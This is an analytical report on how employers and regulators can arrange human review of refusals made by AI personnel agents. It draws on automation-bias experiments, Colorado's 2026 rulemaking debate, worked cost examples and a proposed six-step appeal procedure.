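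David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon offered an explanation in 2020. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and another with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants considered personnel decisions by algorithms less fair than identical decisions by humans, because they thought the algorithm had ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure. The clerk could reasonably suspect the same of an agent that never asked who might cover her afternoons. The warehouse worker may not care who checks a forklift certificate, as long as it is current.

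Adding a human supervisor may not be enough to change this impression. In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged automated loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because overseeing software is different from making the decision. But no participant had a real loan at stake, and workers who are refused leave for an operation may react differently.

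People also value being heard even when it can't change the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a target for a work task. Those who could comment before the experimenter set the target found the process fairest. But students who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, still found the process fairer than students who couldn't comment at all.

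An employer could exploit this by having its agent warmly thank the technician for his hospital letter and then refuse him again. He might feel better treated and still miss his operation. High satisfaction with an appeal process is therefore weak evidence that it corrects mistakes. The presence of a human reviewer is also weak evidence, and the reviewer's accuracy has to be measured separately. If the agent correctly refuses a request without saying why, the harm is smaller, but the worker may waste an evening appealing against a rule she would have accepted with an explanation.

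## Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Most of the rights described so far end with a person reviewing the agent's decision. A manager who approves a refusal before it takes effect usually has only the information the agent used, while someone who reviews it afterwards also has the worker's objection and often new evidence.

People miss many of a machine's mistakes, but how many depends heavily on the task and how they do it. Nearly all the research is about people approving decisions before they take effect. Very little is about contested refusals, and the findings about approval only partly apply to them.

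### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, in the 1990s. It leads people to follow wrong advice from software and to overlook problems that the software didn't flag. The technician's manager could do both, by accepting that the form was late and not noticing that the policy allows late forms when there is a good reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias, which also seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

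Lack of time is one cause of poor review, with or without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 cases in which debt buyers asked a Los Angeles court to rule for them because the debtor hadn't responded. The court's staff spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The court granted all 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

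Time pressure may also make the errors worse without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. A time limit didn't raise that rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and end up further from the right answer.

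Missing information is harder to fix, because even a careful reviewer can't correct what the file doesn't show, as Michigan's fraud investigations demonstrated.

People also defer to a system they think is more accurate than they are. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

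Finally, a manager may worry about blame. If he wrongly overrides the agent, the mistake is his, but if he confirms a wrong refusal, he can blame the software. An employer that counts how many cases he closes per hour also discourages overrides, because they take longer than confirming the agent's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the agent should not harm a reviewer's career.

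### Experiments on approving an AI's recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, 528 Americans chose whom to interview for 16 occupations, in 1,526 usable trials. They had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

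Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had unbiased AI advice or none. When the simulated AI recommended only candidates from one group, participants favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. When its bias was milder, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who thought the advice was poor followed it in some conditions.

This is strong evidence that a person's approval doesn't remove bias from a system, but weaker evidence that people miss mistakes in individual cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in a résumé showed that the AI had picked the wrong one. The bias would be visible only across many decisions. Similarly, a manager who approves refusals one at a time might never notice that the agent refuses carers more often than others.

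The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that took them into account. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

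The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. The discriminatory AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Participants also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and the group on average earned no more with AI than without it.

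People followed the AI much more closely in one experiment than in the other, so no single figure can describe automation bias. The professionals had written down their own preferences before they saw any advice, and they had no reason to treat the applicants as equals. Both factors probably made them more independent of the AI, though not more accurate. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A manager with that attitude may hesitate to overrule an agent that his company has told him to use.

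A third experiment is closer to checking requests against a policy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI. Participants could see the rules on screen while they judged whether the figure was right. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. They were also sometimes too suspicious. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of answers accepted it.

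If this pattern holds at work, a manager will probably notice that the agent has misread a date on the technician's form but may well miss an exception in the policy. The participants were online workers, and managers who use a leave policy every week should do better than they did.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. An employer that makes managers write a justification for every override, but not for a confirmation, should expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

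### When review improved decisions

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether AI could help people check court files like those in Los Angeles. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students also saw an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file that they could check.

The students with AI were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They caught 94% of the cases in which creditors had requested too much money, while the students without AI caught 61%. The students with AI also caught most of the AI's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they did better than the AI alone, but only by one to three percentage points. That difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how much they improved on the AI.

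Some of the students' success was not due to AI. Even students who worked without it rejected more defective cases than the court had, probably because they had a checklist and more time.

Evidence from real work is also encouraging. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In *Research summary*, Gupta (2020) describes this study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. The staff had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

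### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Officials then adopt flawed software that they would otherwise have rejected, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When that person fails, front-line staff get the blame rather than the people who bought or built the system.

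An employer that knows its personnel agent sometimes misses exceptions might have managers confirm every refusal, but the managers could easily miss most of the exceptions too. The company could still tell its staff and regulators that a human makes every decision, and under the GDPR it may have removed the workers' right to a review afterwards.

One reply is that good oversight may still be possible, since Green's evidence shows only bad oversight failing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for oversight to work. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant information, be in a state to act on it (not exhausted, for example) and have intentions that fit the role. The hotline staff seem to have met these conditions reasonably well, but a manager who has to confirm 40 refusals in a morning doesn't.

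Green could answer that employers will rarely pay for such conditions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes this point about general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis itself. Proper review takes the time and expertise that the employer bought the software to save, so the employer can't have both the full savings and full oversight.

The Los Angeles experiment is the best counterexample, since the students with AI were both faster and more accurate. It worked because checking a quotation is quicker than finding the passage in a file that averages 55 pages. Checking may not save as much time in the clerk's case, because whether the office can manage without her is a matter of judgment and the decisive fact isn't in any document. The objection to oversight is therefore weakest for requests that depend on fixed rules and complete records.

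Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve this before the system goes live. He and his critics largely agree about what good oversight needs, but they disagree about whether a law should accept a human reviewer as a safeguard before anyone has tested that reviewer. Green has the better argument here, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had a clear warning and still didn't prevent discrimination.

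### What made reviewers better

The simplest improvement is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from an AI that was always wrong. Those who gave their own verdict before seeing the advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly found that an AI summary of product reviews influenced people most when they read it first, and often changed nothing if they had already read the reviews.

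*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which having people decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, but participants preferred and trusted the designs that showed them the answer straight away. Deciding first also takes longer, so managers may enter a hasty answer to get to the agent's recommendation. An employer would have to check that these first answers sometimes differ from the agent's.

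Immediate feedback combined with a small bonus also helps people catch an AI's mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. That half rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other half, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

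Participants got the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Beck and colleagues gave no feedback but offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, and the bonus made no difference. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in the first experiment, though the bonuses in the two studies also differed in form.

Managers who sign off on refusals get very little feedback, and most of it is about requests they should have refused. If the clerk's manager wrongly approves her new hours, he finds out on the first afternoon when nobody answers the phone, but if he wrongly refuses them, he finds out only if she complains. Over time he could learn to be too strict while believing his judgment is good. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained about this lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance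 on when to override.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the pathology experiment, participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. This lets reviewers see the AI fail before they handle real requests.

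None of this helps if the reviewer can't look beyond the agent's records or change the result.

### Reading override rates

Employers and regulators often look at how frequently reviewers reject the software's recommendations, because that figure is easy to collect. On its own, it is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, and three managers each review the same list.

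| Manager | Overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks the records | 45 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Follows personal preferences | 45 | 5 | 40 | 85 |

The second and third managers override the agent equally often, but the second removes most of its mistakes and the third leaves more mistakes than the agent made. The third manager is plausible, given how the professionals in Italy and Germany used their freedom to override. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

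Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Agudo and colleagues contrast this with the program's poor record, since only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The contrast suggests that officials defer too much, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 3.2% covers all ratings and the 18% covers only the high ones. If most prisoners get a low rating and most of those ratings are right, officials should agree with the program most of the time. It would be more useful to know how often they disagree with a high rating.

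If reviewers never override the agent in thousands of varied cases, that is still a good reason to investigate, because hardly any agent is that accurate. A sudden drop in the override rate is also informative, especially if it follows an increase in workload. But a minimum rate would be a bad target. Colorado's rules treat a decision that differs from the software's output as evidence of genuine human involvement, so an employer might be tempted to have managers reverse a few minor refusals each month.

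To find out whether managers catch mistakes, an employer needs cases with known answers. It can have someone re-decide a random sample of the refusals managers confirmed, without seeing the agent's recommendation, or it can add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and correct them before any worker is affected. It should then count missed mistakes and wrongly reversed decisions separately. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

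### Reviewing a contested refusal

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people review an AI agent's refusal after a worker has contested it. The closest figures come from *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), which analyses 27 appeals at an e-commerce company. Reviewers reversed the original decision in 19 of them. The successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, such as looking up a record, and the unsuccessful ones 2.0. Thorough investigation may uncover mistakes, or reviewers may need more evidence to reverse a decision than to uphold it. Either way, reviewers with time for only two steps would probably have reversed fewer decisions. The researchers used these cases to test software, so the 70% success rate may not be typical.

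Review after a worker objects should work better than approval beforehand. The reviewer knows from the objection where to look, and the worker's evidence comes from outside the agent's records, as the hotline staff's information did. Mistakes should also be more common among contested refusals, and a reviewer who expects to find some is less likely to uphold a refusal without checking it. The high success rates of Seattle's drivers and of Medicare patients show that reviewers do change decisions when someone presents a case, but not how many of the rejected appeals deserved to succeed.

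But the reviewer of a contested decision knows from the start that the company has refused the request, so she can't form a completely independent first opinion. If she is the manager who confirmed the refusal, reversing it also means admitting that she missed something. The experiments on the order of information suggest that it would partly help to have a different person read the technician's request, the hospital letter and the leave policy, and write down a provisional answer before reading the agent's reasons.

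Green's warning applies to appeals too, because an employer can defend an unreliable agent by pointing to its excellent appeal process, even if few workers use it. Approving the technician's leave on appeal helps colleagues who didn't appeal only if the reviewer also reports the missed exception to someone who can fix the agent.

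## How much human review should a routine decision get?

A person who checks every refusal will spend most of the day confirming correct ones, but a company that waits for appeals will never hear about most of its mistakes. Companies and advocacy groups argued over this choice in 2026, when Colorado's attorney general asked for comments on the state's rules for human review.

### The argument in Colorado

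CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from a trade association of technology companies, warned against counting shift assignments and schedule changes as adverse outcomes. Each would then require a notice that carried a right to human review. CCIA said that treating these decisions the same way as dismissals "would overwhelm any realistic compliance regime" and leave less time for the people with the most at stake. For numerous, minor decisions, it wanted lighter review, in which an employer could weigh the cost of a review against the value of the decision and consider whether the worker had pointed to a factual error or simply disagreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* also asked the state to exclude routine operational decisions.

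SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) went further on behalf of banks and brokers. It asked the state to let companies deny human review of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, as long as the notice states the criteria that led to the refusal. Such a rule would fail the warehouse worker. Her notice could correctly say that a swap requires a colleague with a valid forklift certificate, and she would see at once that the agent had an old date, but the company could still refuse to have a person review the decision.

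Advocates for privacy, consumers and children replied that companies shouldn't decide which refusals are minor. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) that whether an outcome is adverse should depend on how the affected person sees it, because companies that judge this themselves can create their own loopholes. The groups also wanted the law to cover eligibility for remote or hybrid work, which many employers would call routine. At a hearing in October, a lawyer for EPIC said that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility.

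A test based only on the worker's view would cover almost everything, since few people are indifferent to a refusal. But the advocates are right that the type of request is a poor guide to how much a refusal harms the worker. Two workers might both ask for Saturday off, one to watch football and the other to see her children on the only day a court allows. The harm from small refusals also adds up, even if each looks routine.

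CCIA's warning about volume is hard to assess because its letter contains no figures. Crenshaw complained that Colorado hadn't published an estimate of the costs either. CCIA also doesn't distinguish between reviewing every refusal and reviewing only the contested ones, which can be a small share of the total.

The two sides are closer in principle than their letters suggest. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) listed factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including how serious and reversible the harm is, what a review would cost, how useful the available evidence would be, and the size of the company. CCIA had asked for several of the same factors. But the draft also required the company to prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable. The burden of proof matters a great deal for small decisions, because a worker won't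 pay for a study of her employer's costs to contest the loss of one Saturday.

### Should there be a right to a human decision?

The dispute over cost stems from a more basic one about whether people should have a right to a human decision at all. Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right, according to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper. These endorsements usually appear in ethics guidelines and concern important decisions, such as court rulings and home loans.

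In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Huq pointed out that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. He examined the possible justifications for it and found none of them adequate, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. He thinks people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

The clerk's case shows why this is appealing. A human manager might also have looked at the roster, seen two empty afternoons and refused without asking anyone about cover. She would be better off with an agent that asked. But "better" describes a system's results over many cases, which a worker can't observe. An agent that is right 99% of the time may be better than any manager, but the technician still needs somebody to read his hospital letter if his request is among the 1% it gets wrong.

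In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025), a labour lawyer at Oxford, also doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. He argues that Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies one rule to lending, health care, public services and work, will be too vague in some settings and too rigid in others, and that national authorities and courts already contradict each other about what it covers. He adds that human intervention can make decisions worse, citing earlier work on the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a human and a machine working together will combine the strengths of both, when they may combine the weaknesses.

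He would replace the general ban with narrower ones, such as a ban on automated dismissals, and involve people at other points. Workers would help shape a system before the employer uses it, people could challenge individual decisions afterwards, and someone would regularly review the effects of the whole system. He thinks routine refusals still need human attention, but that it does more good at these points than when a manager just clicks "confirm".

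In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend the right to challenge an individual decision. They observe that American proposals mostly regulate whole systems in advance, and want to add an individual right modelled on due process. In their account, the law can set out the procedure for contesting a decision in detail or leave it open, and it can offer only a procedure or also define what outcome the person is entitled to. The GDPR leaves the procedure open, while ERISA has detailed rules for appeals and also lets the worker sue for the benefit.

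For routine requests, a right to contest a decision is easier to justify than a right to have a human decide first. The warehouse worker loses nothing if software checks her certificate, as long as a person will look at the new one when she sends it. But many people would feel that their employer owes them a human decision about dismissal even if the software were more accurate, and accuracy figures can't settle whether they are right. Shany (2023) approaches the question from international law, comparing the arguments for a human decision with those that have won recognition for other new human rights.

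### An example with 10,000 requests

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a month for a large employer and refuses 1,500 of them, 90 of those wrongly. These invented figures make it possible to compare different kinds of review.

If 10% of the 90 wrongly refused workers appeal, reviewers see nine of the mistakes. If they correct 70% of them, they fix about six. Having a person review all 1,500 refusals with the same accuracy would fix 63. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 250 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

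Each correction therefore takes roughly four hours of work, or about 160 euros if an hour costs the employer 40 euros. That is a lot to spend correcting a decision about the salesman's 60-euro dinner, but very little for one about the technician's operation.

The results change considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Mistakes fixed through appeals | Mistakes fixed by reviewing every refusal |
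|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 63, in 250 hours |
| Only 1% of wrongly refused workers appeal | Fewer than 1 | 63, in 250 hours |
| Half of them appeal | 32 | 63, in 250 hours |
| Reviewers of every refusal spend two minutes on each and catch 20% of mistakes | 6 | 18, in 50 hours |
| The agent makes 20 wrong refusals instead of 90 | 1 | 14, in 250 hours |

The example favors full review because it assumes the same 70% accuracy for both methods. Reviewers should do better on appeals, where they also have the worker's evidence. But even the hurried reviewers who catch 20% of mistakes fix more than appeals do, unless at least 29% of the wrongly refused workers appeal.

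Reviewers also reverse some correct refusals. If they reversed 2% of the 1,410 correct refusals, full review would add about 28 mistaken approvals a month.

The same figures help to test CCIA's warning. If 5% of the correctly refused workers also appeal, the employer gets about 80 appeals a month, which take 40 hours at half an hour each. That shouldn't overwhelm a company that receives 10,000 requests. But AI tools make appeals easier to write. If half of all refused workers appealed, the 750 appeals would take 375 hours, more than it would take to check every refusal for ten minutes beforehand. CCIA's concern would then be realistic, especially if an appeal about a shift swap for this Saturday had to wait behind one about an old expense claim.

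### What a random audit adds

So far the example treats each mistake separately. Suppose instead that 60 of the 90 wrong refusals come from one outdated meal limit, and the other 30 have unrelated causes.

Each month an auditor picks 100 refusals at random and decides them again without seeing the agent's answer. At half an hour each, this takes 50 hours. The sample will contain four of the meal-limit refusals on average. If the auditor recognises 70% of the mistakes she sees, she has about a 94% chance of catching at least one of these in the first month.

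The employer needs to find only one dinner claim that the agent wrongly refused under the old limit. It can then search its records for the others, pay all 60 claims and correct the limit so that the mistakes don't recur next month. This fixes nearly as many mistakes as full review would, in a fifth of the time. If the limit was wrong for half a year, the search will find about 360 claims.

The 94% figure assumes that the auditor's judgment varies from case to case. If she misunderstands the policy in the same way as the agent, she will miss the mistake every time. If she recognised only 31% of policy mistakes, as participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment did, her chance of catching it would fall to about 71%.

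Random audits are also bad at finding rare problems. If a rule wrongly affects three people a month, the sample has only a 19% chance of including any of them. Exceptions for disabled workers may well be that rare, so the auditor should examine a much larger share of medical cases, or all of them.

The benefit of an audit depends mainly on how many mistakes share a cause. If all 90 mistakes were unrelated, the auditor would see about six and correct about four. Shared causes are probably more common with an agent than with human managers. Among fifty managers, some will read a policy correctly and others will misread it in different ways, but an agent usually works from the same text for everybody.

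### Four designs

The next table compares four ways of arranging review for the same 90 wrong refusals, assuming that 60 come from the meal limit. For review triggered by stakes or uncertainty, we assume that the employer sends 300 refusals to a person, who spends 20 minutes on each, and that these 300 include half of the wrong refusals.

| Design | Hours a month | Wrong refusals fixed | Mistakes it tends to miss |
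|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal only | 40 | 6 | Those that workers don't notice or don't dare to contest |
| The agent approves, but only a person refuses | 250 | 63 | Those caused by facts missing from the file |
| Review triggered by stakes or uncertainty | 100 | 32 | Those in requests that look small and clear |
| Random audit with group-wide correction | 50 | About 60 | One-off mistakes, rare problems and harm that can't wait |

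If only a person can refuse a request, the worker never receives an agent's mistaken refusal, so she doesn't lose her Saturday while waiting for a correction. Counting review hours leaves out this benefit. In the EU, Article 22 may require this design anyway for requests with a significant effect. The employer should still offer an appeal to catch mistakes caused by missing facts.

A trigger for human review is only as reliable as the signal it uses. Stakes are the easier signal, since an employer can send every refusal of medical leave to a person. The employer can also count earlier refusals, so that a worker's third rejected shift swap in two months gets a review even though the first two didn't. This would address much of the advocates' concern about routine decisions without requiring a review of each one.

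Uncertainty is harder to detect. An employer can run a request several times and call in a person if the answers differ. But an agent that has no record of the clerk's arrangement will probably refuse her every time, because the roster looks complete. SIFMA argues that software that only picks out cases for human review shouldn't count as influencing the decision. That is reasonable for the cases it picks out, if the person then decides them afresh, but the software also determines which cases no person will review.

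None of the four designs, as described, catches wrongful approvals. If 2% of the 8,500 approvals are wrong, that makes 170 mistakes a month, nearly twice as many as the wrongful refusals. The workers who benefit have no reason to complain, but their colleagues may suffer. If the agent approves a swap with someone whose certificate really has expired, an unqualified driver will operate a forklift on Saturday. If it approves the clerk's new hours and nobody has agreed to cover for her, the other clerks will have to do her afternoon work.

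Colleagues affected by a bad approval usually can't use the rights described in this report, which mostly belong to the person whose request the agent decided. If only a person can refuse a request, bad approvals may become more common, because refusing then takes ten minutes more of the employer's time than approving. An employer should therefore audit approvals too and give colleagues a simple way to report a bad one. It should be slow to withdraw a bad approval that isn't dangerous, since the worker may already have bought plane tickets. Correcting the rule for future requests is usually enough.

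A combination of checks works better than any single design when mistakes share causes. Suppose a person spends half an hour on each of the 150 most serious proposed refusals, which contain nine mistakes, an auditor samples 100 of the others, and everyone can appeal. This takes about 165 hours a month and fixes nearly 70 of the 90 mistakes. If none of the mistakes share a cause, however, it fixes only about 16, and reviewing every refusal is far more effective. An employer can't know whether its agent's mistakes share causes until it has audited the agent, so it would be sensible to review every refusal for the first few months and reduce the checks only when the results justify it.

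### From refusal to remedy

Colorado's August draft contains much of a good procedure for contested refusals. The state revised the draft before adopting its rules in November, but employers anywhere could use the draft's ideas. The procedure for the company's four employees could have six steps.

1. The employer sends a notice with the refusal, giving the specific reason and a link for objecting. Under the draft, the company must offer at least two ways to make a request, keep the number of steps to a minimum and not require a new account. CCIA's suggestion of a short first notice, with more detail on request, would suit a shift swap well.

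2. The employer pauses the effects of the refusal where it can. The draft required this while a company corrects data or reviews a decision. SIFMA objected that the statute contains no such duty, whereas Contestability's comment asked for protection from avoidable harm during a review. Pausing a refusal isn't the same as granting the request. The employer can keep the Saturday slot open, or wait before recording the technician's absence as unexcused. If it can't pause anything, it should answer before the date that matters to the worker, since a correct decision on Monday is no use for a swap on Saturday.

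3. The worker sends new evidence. The draft lets people explain why they want a review, say which information is wrong and attach documents. If the company got personal data from someone else and has nothing to support it, the person's own statement is enough to show that the data are inaccurate. The reviewer should also look for evidence that the worker can't provide, for instance by phoning the clerk's supervisor.

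4. A different person reviews the case. Under the draft, this should be someone who neither made the decision nor works under the person who did, whenever feasible, and senior managers may not steer the result. SIFMA argues that competence and authority matter more than a separate department. A small company can satisfy both by asking the manager of another team. The reviewer then has to choose the right kind of review. If the software malfunctioned, the company can correct it and run the request again. If the software lacked an important fact, another run would repeat the mistake, so a person has to weigh the new evidence. The draft's example is a tenant whose landlord's software counted rule violations without showing that an investigation had cleared her of some of them.

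5. The reviewer gives a reasoned answer. It should respond to the worker's actual objection, say what the reviewer looked at and, if the refusal stands, explain where she can go next. CCIA accepts that a reviewer should document having considered the case, but doesn't want reviewers to have to repeat the software's whole analysis. For most requests they wouldn't need to. The technician's answer only has to say whether his hospital stay was a good reason for a late form, and why.

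6. The employer repairs whatever caused the mistake and looks for other people it affected. The reviewer should record the cause and report it to someone who can fix it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which could let a union demand this search when the employer doesn't start it. Some losses are easy to make good, such as an unpaid expense claim. Nobody can give the warehouse worker her Saturday back, but the company can offer her first choice of the next free one. It can also update her colleague's certificate, so that the agent stops refusing everyone who tries to swap with him.
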